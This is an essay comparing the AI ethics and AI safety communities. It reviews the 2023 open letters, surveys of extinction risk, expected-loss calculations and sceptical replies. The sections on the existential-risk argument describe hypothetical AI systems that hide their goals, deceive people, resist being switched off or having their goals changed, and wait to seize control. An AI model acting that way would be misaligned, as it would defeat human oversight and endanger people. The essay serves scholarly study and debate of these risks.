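# Safety-community critiques of AI ethics, and how ethics scholars answer them

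## AI ethics, AI safety and the quarrel between them

AI ethics and AI safety are both fields of research and advocacy on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics study fairness, accountability, transparency, labour, privacy and power, and concentrate on harms that are already occurring. People in AI safety try to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, under human control and free of catastrophic failure. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. Ethics scholars write about biased software, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use, while safety researchers ask what happens once AI systems can rival humanity for control. Even so, the two groups have quarrelled in public for years over which dangers deserve attention and whether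 the other side argues in good faith.

### Where the two fields come from

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies. Researchers and policy bodies later drafted lists of high-level principles, and according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) the field settled around fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, with particular attention to the experience of communities that AI systems affect. Its scholars publish mainly at two peer-reviewed conferences founded in 2018, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 1,775 papers from the two by July 2025 in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*.

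Bristow and colleagues trace the central problem of AI safety to mid-twentieth-century control theory, and most of the safety community's present members to a circle of people who want to reduce the risk of human extinction. Many of them came through effective altruism, a movement that asks how to do the most good with limited resources, or through its offshoot longtermism. Longtermists hold that a vast number of people may live in the future, and that the value of an action today depends largely on how it affects them.

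For a long time, AI safety researchers had little to test their ideas on. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson recalls that he came across the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about AI around 2006 but kept his distance for years. He argued that a science needs either experiments or rigorous mathematics so that researchers can find out when they are wrong, and that AI safety seemed to have neither. He changed his mind when systems such as OpenAI's text model GPT-3 gave safety researchers something to experiment on.

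AI safety still has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it. Much of the newest work appears as preprints and blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect some of their 1,780 safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Ethics scholars will therefore miss much of what safety researchers argue if they read only conference proceedings, and a safety researcher who relies on preprints and forum posts can easily go years without reading a FAccT paper.

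### Four terms

Present harms are those that deployed AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance or wrongful decisions. In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2022) gives a standard example, in which a system trained on biased data refuses a woman a credit card limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications.

Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which people survive but never regain control from a machine would therefore count. In Häggström's account of how this might happen, an AI with goals of its own hides them while people could still stop it, then seizes control once it is strong enough. Bristow and colleagues point out that ethics scholars sometimes use "existential" more broadly, for anything that threatens the existence of a particular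 person or community. This difference alone can lead the two sides to misunderstand each other.

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. Aaronson gives the example of a language model that has read a great deal of racist invective on the internet. Given a racist passage, it may well continue in the same vein, because its designers trained it to predict the next words, even though they never wanted that result. He classes the example as AI ethics, but it is also a clear case of misalignment. Some writers, including Aaronson, also use "alignment" as a name for the whole safety community.

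A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In March 2023 the obvious example was OpenAI's GPT-4, but developers have since surpassed it many times.

Writers used to divide the issues into "near-term" and "long-term", but both terms now face objections. Häggström wants to drop "long-term" because forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive have shortened. In 2020 the most careful estimate put it about three decades away, but by 2024 many people in and around the leading laboratories spoke of less than ten years. Bristow and colleagues object to "near-term" because discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and because the term can make people who worry about discrimination sound short-sighted.

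### The quarrel in 2022 and 2023

Piper was already writing about two divided factions in August 2022, but the line that stuck came from a talk Aaronson gave three months later, while on a year's leave at OpenAI. He told the effective altruism club at the University of Texas that he had needed to learn, as a newcomer, that AI ethics and AI alignment are "two communities that despise each other". He compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. Warning that he was radically oversimplifying, he described one group that worries about racist AI and greedy companies and another that expects a superintelligent machine to kill everyone. He thought politics fed the hostility, since the ethics people were almost all on the left and the alignment people were often centrists or libertarians. He wanted a single scientific field that covered every worry, from the most immediate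 to the most speculative. He posted the transcript on 28 November 2022.

OpenAI released ChatGPT within days, and users soon got around the measures meant to stop it from producing racist slurs and drug recipes. On 12 December, in a passage that Häggström quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander urged people who want less racist AI now and people who fear that AI will kill them later to get on the same side. He argued that the leading companies do not know how to control their systems, and that neither group will get its way until the companies learn how.

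On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They asked whether people should automate away all jobs, build minds that might one day replace humans, or let machines flood the public with propaganda. They also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, according to the institute's website.

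The letter cites a 2021 FAccT paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", alongside Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics use "stochastic parrot" for a language model that recombines its training text without understanding it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They asked for rules that force companies to disclose their training data and model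 designs and to take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people these systems affect, such as immigrants at "digital border walls", artists whose work companies take, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems.

The complaint is fair about exploited workers and stolen data, which the signatories did not mention, although they did worry about jobs that machines might take. It goes too far on synthetic media, because the signatories asked about propaganda and untruth, and the reply itself acknowledges that they proposed watermarking. The main disagreement between the two texts was over which danger should set the agenda. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also said it was unclear what would count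 as more powerful than GPT-4.

In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had begun to speak publicly about the dangers of the technology, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), warned against science fiction "dressed up as science" and pointed to risks that were "real and here now". On 30 May the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The release also says that the harms people already feel need to be addressed, but the statement does not mention them.

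*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day on the website fast.ai, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, a war with nuclear dangers and climate change were all pressing then. It added that if the signatories really believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

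In late June the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It is the best-known version of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. Price and Connelly (2023), two scholars with ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in July with *Nature and the Machines*, which asked the editors to reconsider and argued that they had no body of expertise to set against the scientists raising the alarm.

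### What safety advocates charge

Safety advocates have made a set of charges of their own against AI ethics:

- Ethics scholars leave out the largest stakes, namely human extinction and the loss of human control.
- They dismiss the arguments for extinction risk without answering them.
- They attack the motives and ideology of the people who raise the risk instead of weighing their reasons.
- They write off real progress in AI as hype.
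- They let content moderation, the business of deciding which outputs or posts to allow and blocking the rest, pass for safety.
- They avoid technical work.
- They rely on governance tools that will not scale to frontier models, let alone to superhuman ones.
- They tied AI regulation to a partisan equity agenda, and so helped to provoke a backlash against safety rules.

The safety community's critiques of AI ethics are mostly countercharges. Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". From the safety side he found little more than an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and a comparison by Hinton, who called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias but insisted that bias also needs urgent attention. Häggström is a party to the dispute, since he places himself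 mostly on the safety side and signed the pause letter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who do not write as partisans of either camp, also find outright confrontation more common in ethics papers.

Ethics scholars have a different grievance. They feel ignored, and counting who told whom to be quiet does not capture that. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that safety advocates dismissed ethics scholars' concerns as "pet issues" and ignored their expertise. They also report complaints that employers penalised some researchers for raising algorithmic harms, while the same companies later at least professed concern for safety.

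### Two labels, many positions

Neither AI safety nor AI ethics has a common programme. Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment* divides the safety side into an "Orthodox" wing and a "Reform" wing, which he thinks includes much of the field. He says the Orthodox expect a few elite engineers to decide within a decade or two whether humanity survives, and consider climate change and the future of democracy minor by comparison. Ethics scholars are also divided. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors attacked the pause letter, while its signatories included Danielle Allen, who directed Harvard's centre for ethics, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol.

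Bristow and colleagues list further disputes that cut across the two camps, such as whether intelligence can be measured and whether openly released models are dangerous. They also find that the political left and right are each divided over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. Another group, the accelerationists, fears excessive caution more than it fears AI. In a public debate in June 2023, one of them, Yann LeCun of Meta, argued alongside Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the ethicists, that existential risk from AI was not real.

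Many people share the concerns of both fields. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, worry about catastrophe and still want present harms on the agenda, and an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now has both words in its name. Such people remain a minority among those who publish. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that over 80% of research collaborations stay within one field. Emily Bender rejects the idea that the fields split, calling the word "schism" ahistorical in a July 2023 post that OODA Loop reproduces. She has a point, since the two fields drew on largely separate communities from the start.

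The argument has since moved on from open letters about systems that nobody had built. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. About 134,000 people have signed. During 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, accessed real computer systems without authorization, and leaders of AI laboratories publicly called for slower development. Such a break-in is a present harm to the system's owner and also a loss of control of the kind that safety researchers had been describing for years.

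## The charge that ethics work leaves out the largest stakes

Some safety advocates worry that work confined to algorithmic harms amounts to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, an image that Bristow and colleagues record among the safety community's complaints. These advocates reason from expected loss, multiplying the size of a possible loss by its probability and comparing the result with other losses. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

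- Severity: human extinction would be worse than any harm AI systems cause now.
- Probability: the chance that AI will cause extinction is not negligible.
- Reducibility: extra work can lower that chance.
- Neglect: few people do that work.
- Conclusion: a field concerned with the harms of AI should give extinction weight.

Hardly anyone in the dispute rejects the severity premise. The neglect premise is a supporting one that bears on how much difference one more researcher would make. Of the remaining two premises, probability and reducibility, most of the debate has been about probability, and Häggström treats whether the risk is real as a core issue between the two fields. But the calculation multiplies probability by reducibility, so an estimate of reducibility is just as necessary, and far fewer people have tried to provide one.

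### A worked example

If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. If the chance is only 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, which is still enormous compared with most public dangers. Expected loss alone doesn't make the case for working on the problem, because it measures only the problem's size. The benefit of the work is the expected loss multiplied by the share of the risk that the work removes. The table shows the expected lives saved by an effort that removes a tenth of the risk and by one that removes a thousandth.

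| Chance of extinction | Expected loss | Effort removes a tenth of the risk | Effort removes a thousandth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 | 800 |

The alternative might be a programme that costs the same and is certain to save 100,000 lives. Safety work saves far more lives in expectation if the risk of extinction is 1% and the work removes a tenth of it. It saves fewer if the work removes a tenth of a 0.01% risk, or only a thousandth of a 1% risk. The two options are equal when safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000. An advocate can therefore be right that the risk is 1% and still be wrong about where the next grant should go.

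The comparison also favors safety work because most of the harms ethics scholars study are not fatal. A count of deaths leaves out a woman the police wrongly arrested or a man who was denied housing because of a scoring system. Adding those harms to the table would require deciding how many of them equal one death.

### Where the probabilities come from

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), describes the group's fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at leading machine-learning conferences or in a leading journal. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. AI Impacts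 asked them for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 survey the median was 5%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%.

Multiplying these answers by 8 billion would not give the expected number of deaths, because the question also covers disempowerment, which might leave most people alive. The general version of the question also sets no date, although another version asks about the next hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every respondent who completed the 2023 survey saw two different questions on the subject, and the four variants all produced medians of 5% or 10%, so the answers do not seem to depend on one particular wording. Other answers in the same survey series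 do depend on wording. In the fourth round, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in May and June 2026 from its standing panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction. They estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period, a far lower bar than extinction. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1% and 10%. The highest estimate is 125 times the lowest, and the two differ only in the date and the assumed pace of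 progress.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI accounting for about 3 points. Researchers inside the laboratories often give higher estimates, several of which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates or slows the technology. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively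 zero.

Ethics scholars answer that numbers like these have no sound basis. Bristow and colleagues complain, among other things, that safety advocates assign probabilities to catastrophic scenarios without evidence. The press took up the same doubt, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Much of this is right, since nobody has a record of past AI takeovers from which to compute a frequency. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses such figures in its model but calls them "rough numerical guesses". It is also unclear whose guesses should count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, while Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts sample probably contains too few people from the frontier laboratories. *Why do Experts Disagree* finds that many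 skilled machine-learning researchers know little of the core safety arguments, which a safety advocate can read as a reason to discount low estimates. But people who already fear catastrophe are also more likely to study it. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average answer before anyone had spoken was 50.5%, on a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 16.2%.

Repetition can also make a figure look firmer than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question and got the figure in its title, but it warns that the models are probably repeating published polls.

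Still, the objection proves less than some critics want. If nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can know that it is too small to matter, and a scholar who ranks extinction below present harms by expected loss has made an estimate of her own. In the worked example, her ranking holds only if the probability times the reducible share is below 1 in 80,000. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim and needs the same kind of defence as a claim of 10%.

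### Whether extra work lowers the risk

None of these estimates measures how much a given effort would reduce the danger. The institute's panel comes closest, because its forecasts differ so much between slow and rapid progress, and forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Their answers suggest that if a government can slow AI development, it can also lower the risk. That inference is loose, because a world in which AI happens to progress slowly may be safer for other reasons, and the panel did not forecast the effects of any particular policy.

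The record of alignment research doesn't settle the question either. Häggström, who wants more of this research, wrote in 2024 that there was not yet a convincing plan for solving the problem. A safety advocate will say that more work is most valuable on an unsolved problem with large stakes. A sceptic can reply that if years of effort have not produced a plan, the next researcher is unlikely to remove even a thousandth of the risk. Without a way to measure progress, either could be right.

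Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, do give a number, and they do so without the most contested part of the safety case, the appeal to future people who would never live. Many longtermists rest their case on that appeal. Shulman and Thornley object that many people do not see this as an overwhelming moral loss, and that a government that did would have to impose extreme burdens on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk. They instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use to decide whether a road-safety rule is worth its price.

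Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for pandemics, 5% for nuclear war), they derive a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They then suppose that a decade of preventive measures costs less than $400 billion and lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses to value small reductions in the risk of death, the saving is worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive,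 so the benefits exceed the cost even if later generations are given no value.

This may not prove much about AI, since about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemise would go to preventing pandemics and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. But so small a sum may not have to achieve much. By their method, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is about 0.15% of the decade's risk from AI if that risk is 1%, but about 15% of it if the risk is 0.01%, a much harder target. The estimate that the whole programme would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is also a judgement. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in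 a thousand of them.

Even so, scholars cannot answer this argument just by rejecting longtermism, because it rests only on the claim that people now alive should not die. Shulman and Thornley also supply a little evidence for the neglect premise. They welcome $20 million in safety grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023 as a promising step, and that is a fiftieth of what their programme would spend on AI in an average year. The $20 million excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

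### Hinton's comparison

Geoffrey Hinton compared the two kinds of harm more bluntly than most. In 2020 Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper (she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned). Hinton, who also worked there, made no public comment. When CNN's Jake Tapper asked him about it in 2023, he answered that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that he stood by this when the magazine asked him. He thought that machines far more intelligent than people would endanger humanity more than prejudice does if they replaced us, but he added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

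The reporter summed this up as Hinton caring more about his hypothetical than about present reality, which leaves out the second half of his answer. He ranked the two dangers by how much humanity stands to lose, but he also called the smaller one urgent. These views are compatible. Innovation Leader reported six concerns about AI that Hinton set out in a discussion, with bias and discrimination listed first and the danger of a takeover among the others.

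Margaret Mitchell, who once led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru, complained to Fortune (2023) that Hinton had the "privilege" of skipping past the discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography that AI already spreads, and that he had said nothing during his decade of influence at the company. Hinton explained his silence to Rolling Stone by saying that colleagues he trusted disagreed about Gebru's dismissal. Mitchell's complaint counts against his record as an ally, but it has no bearing on whether his ranking of the risks is right, because that doesn't depend on who states it.

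### The prior claim of people already badly off

An ethics scholar can accept every number in the worked example and still reject the ranking, because a sum of lives does not account for who loses them. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, aimed at the interests of the greatest number, and the ethics agenda as prioritarian or egalitarian. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when the person who receives it is worse off, and egalitarians object to inequality itself.

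*These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* gives examples of the people ethics scholars have in mind. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for white men. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours because of a false facial-recognition match. Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics says caseworkers in Los Angeles repeatedly told an older Black woman that her score on a "vulnerability index" made her ineligible for housing. The woman got a review only after she cornered a city official at a public event.

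Giving such people priority changes the arithmetic. If a life in the worst-off tenth of humanity counts for ten, and the certain programme saves only people from that tenth, its 100,000 lives count as a million. But extinction would kill the worst-off tenth too. Those 800 million deaths count as 8 billion, and the other 7.2 billion bring the total to 15.2 billion. The two options are then equal when safety work cuts the risk of extinction by about 1 in 15,000, rather than 1 in 80,000, so it has to be about five times as effective. That reverses the ranking for someone who thinks the risk is small or hard to reduce, but makes little difference to someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that work can remove a tenth of it.

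A stricter version of the priority answer does not use weights. It holds that someone wronged by a police force has a claim against that force, which no number of expected lives saved elsewhere can cancel. I think this is right about what the police owe Woodruff. It is much less help in deciding how a foundation should divide next year's research money, because nobody affected by that choice has a claim against the foundation like Woodruff's against the police.

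A related objection concerns the claim that "everyone" is in danger. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team, told Rolling Stone that the people who fear extinction tend to be wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so look elsewhere for the world's biggest problems. Their motives do not affect the argument, but unequal exposure to harm does. Shulman and Thornley assume that every person runs the same risk of dying in a global catastrophe. This is harmless for literal extinction but almost certainly false for a disaster that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, because people with savings, land or a working government would have better odds of surviving. The calculation would rate two policies that prevent the same number of deaths as equal, even if they protected very different people.

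### Whether "leaves out" is a fair description

A scholar who studies hiring software is not denying that a superhuman AI could be dangerous, any more than a cardiologist who never writes about cancer is denying that cancer kills. Häggström himself describes the two fields as a division of labour, and says the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethics scholars' work.

The expected-loss argument does not show that the division is a mistake either. If it succeeds, it shows that society should pay somebody to work on extinction risk. Whether an ethics scholar should do that work depends again on reducibility, in this case how much of the risk that scholar could remove. An expert on labour law who switches to alignment research may remove none, while giving up work on exploited data workers that few others can do. Safety researchers make the same kind of choice when they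 leave discrimination to others.

Ethics scholars probably also address some of the largest stakes short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, the experts gave five risks a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Three of these, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power, are familiar subjects in AI ethics. The other two were dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. A $100 billion loss is a much lower threshold than a million deaths, so the result does not show that unemployment is as serious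 as extinction.

The charge does apply, however, to some ethics scholars who go beyond choosing their own subject and pass judgment on existential risk. Meredith Whittaker called it a "ghost story", and the "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors called digital minds imaginary. Others tell governments which dangers to put first. Anyone who does that is comparing the two kinds of harm, and owes the public some account of how likely extinction is and how much could be done about it.

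## The charge that extinction arguments are dismissed without an answer

Safety advocates want critics to say which step in the case for existential risk they reject. Häggström lays out that case as three premises and a conclusion.

- Capability: it is possible to build a machine that far surpasses people in the mental abilities needed to take over the world.
- Timing: developers could build one in the not-too-distant future.
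- Goals: unless developers align such a machine with human values, it may acquire very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.
- Conclusion: developers who keep making AI more capable without solving alignment risk creating a superintelligent machine that comes into conflict with humanity and may even destroy it.

Häggström defends the capability premise by pointing to evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, and it would be strange if the result were the best possible mind. Engineers can imitate its methods and also study the human brain. He considers the objection that only living things can be intelligent extremely speculative. It is harder to judge when machines will surpass people, because a model may do better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He gives most weight to the ability to do AI research, since machines that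 had it could speed up the development of their successors.

The goals premise rests on two ideas, which he takes from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. One is the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. The usual example is a machine that is brilliant at chemistry, logistics and persuasion and uses all three to make as many paperclips as possible. People find this absurd because they don't care much about paperclips, but the machine isn't reasoning badly.

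According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means are useful for almost every final goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can't make more after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to gather resources, to improve itself and to stop anyone from changing its goal. The same would be true if its goal were to prove theorems or cure a disease.

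Neither thesis shows that an advanced AI will be dangerous, since orthogonality only establishes that a clever machine *could* have harmful goals. Häggström therefore adds that only a tiny fraction of possible goals give priority to human welfare, and that even a small departure from human values could be disastrous. He answers the objection that a machine without a robot body can't do much harm by arguing that it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. He accepts that nobody has proved the premise about goals, but thinks it has enough support that ignoring it would be foolish.

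He writes that ethicists who oppose talk of existential risk ought to explain where this argument goes wrong, but that they rarely do, and that when they do their counterarguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". He infers that they have no strong ones, and looks for psychological explanations instead. That inference is weak, because a scholar may have a good reply and never publish it if nobody in her field asks for one, or if she thinks the people predicting disaster should have to prove their case.

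### "Just science fiction"

One of Häggström's two examples comes from the Munk debate of June 2023, whose motion, as Griffiths (2023) gives it, was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute (and a different person from Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google), dismissed the risk there as "just science fiction". Her reply disputes none of the argument's premises. Häggström answers that a person in 1920 would have thought the same of a moon landing, and a person in 2017 of GPT-4. He chose fiction that came true, and much fiction never has. Still, he is right that an event's resemblance to a film plot is no evidence that it won't happen. At most, the resemblance is a reason to check the premises more carefully, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

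But Mitchell had said more in an interview with El País in April 2024, two months before Häggström finished his essay. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the interview, in which she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative, and said she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". The second statement denies the goals premise. She gave little argument for it, but it shows safety advocates where she disagrees.

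His other example is an October 2023 panel debate with Virginia Dignum, a well-known AI ethicist. He calls it typical of how such counterarguments fail, but he doesn't report what she argued, so readers can't judge whether he is right. Even a poor showing on one panel would be weak evidence about a whole field. Dignum had also taken a position in print. Umeå University's *AGI Alarmism* (2025), the announcement of a philosophy seminar that was later cancelled, lists a 2019 work of hers among the opponents of "AGI alarmism", alongside a 2016 work by Floridi and a 2021 work by Crane. The announcement defines an alarmist as someone who thinks there is a significant chance that AI will match human intelligence across a wide range of domains relatively soon, and that people ought now to act on that possibility or at least consider it. An opponent might reject that forecast, or accept it but deny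 that anyone should act yet.

### Whether a superintelligent machine would know better

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make an objection like Mitchell's in a journal article, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?* They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. Orthogonality is plausible for the instrumental kind. But they think a machine able to outwit humanity in every field would need the general kind, and such a machine should be able to work out that killing people for the sake of paperclips is wrong. They conclude that safety advocates use "intelligence" in two senses, and that the argument fails if the word keeps one meaning throughout.

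Häggström replies that they have confused facts with values. Killing people for paperclips is wrong by human values, but the machine is not guaranteed to share them. It could understand human morality perfectly, and use that understanding to predict and deceive people, without caring about morality at all.

This reply is persuasive, but it depends on a view about morality that some philosophers reject. They hold that there are moral truths and that any fully rational agent who grasped one would be moved by it. They have not confused facts with values, because on their view some facts are about value and bring motivation with them. This old dispute in moral philosophy remains unsettled, so it would be unwise to count on moral truths motivating such a machine when deciding whether to build it. Even if they would motivate any fully rational agent, a machine could become powerful before it became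 fully rational.

### Physical limits

The most detailed reply from outside academic philosophy is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in July 2023. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their two colleagues are AI researchers, not ethicists, and one is a vice president at Google. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, then argue that it would still have great difficulty wiping people out.

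They begin by disputing the common idea that more intelligent species naturally destroy less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering the environment, and that none of these applies to AI at present. AI cannot hunt people, and it doesn't compete with them for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. Its effect on the climate depends on how people choose to power data centres.

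They argue that a superintelligence would presumably notice that it depends on people, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity. It could decide it didn't need humans only if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without them. Robotics is advancing far more slowly than software, so such an economy would take a long time to build, and people could halt the process at each major step.

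These are good reasons to doubt that extinction could follow soon after the first superintelligent machine. They are less reassuring about the longer term, because a machine that depends on people "for now" has a reason to wait until it doesn't. Häggström expects a capable machine with goals of its own to do this. Dependence on human labour also doesn't protect human freedom. A machine could keep people alive and working while permanently making all the important decisions, which still counts as an existential risk.

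Richards and colleagues do consider whether a machine could manipulate people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. They recommend tackling the kinds of manipulation that already exist by teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as companies do against phishing. This would help against a mediocre manipulator, but they offer no reason to think defences built for today's scams would work against a machine far more persuasive than any human.

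Their conclusion is more modest than the essay's title. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "not an impossibility", support some research into it, and object mainly to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war. They compare such a ranking to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. The comparison works against arguments that treat extinction as infinitely bad, but it doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit calculation, which counts a finite number of lives.

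### Human failings and chances to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues take up the remark that scepticism about existential risk appears mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, while the case for taking the risk seriously has a substantial academic literature. They found "hardly any" scholarly publications that set out the sceptical view systematically, and name Müller and Cannon's article as an exception. To correct the imbalance, they restated three popular sceptical arguments as premises and conclusions. One is the distraction argument, which needs separate discussion. The other two are about whether superintelligence is worth worrying about at all. The journal version, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*.

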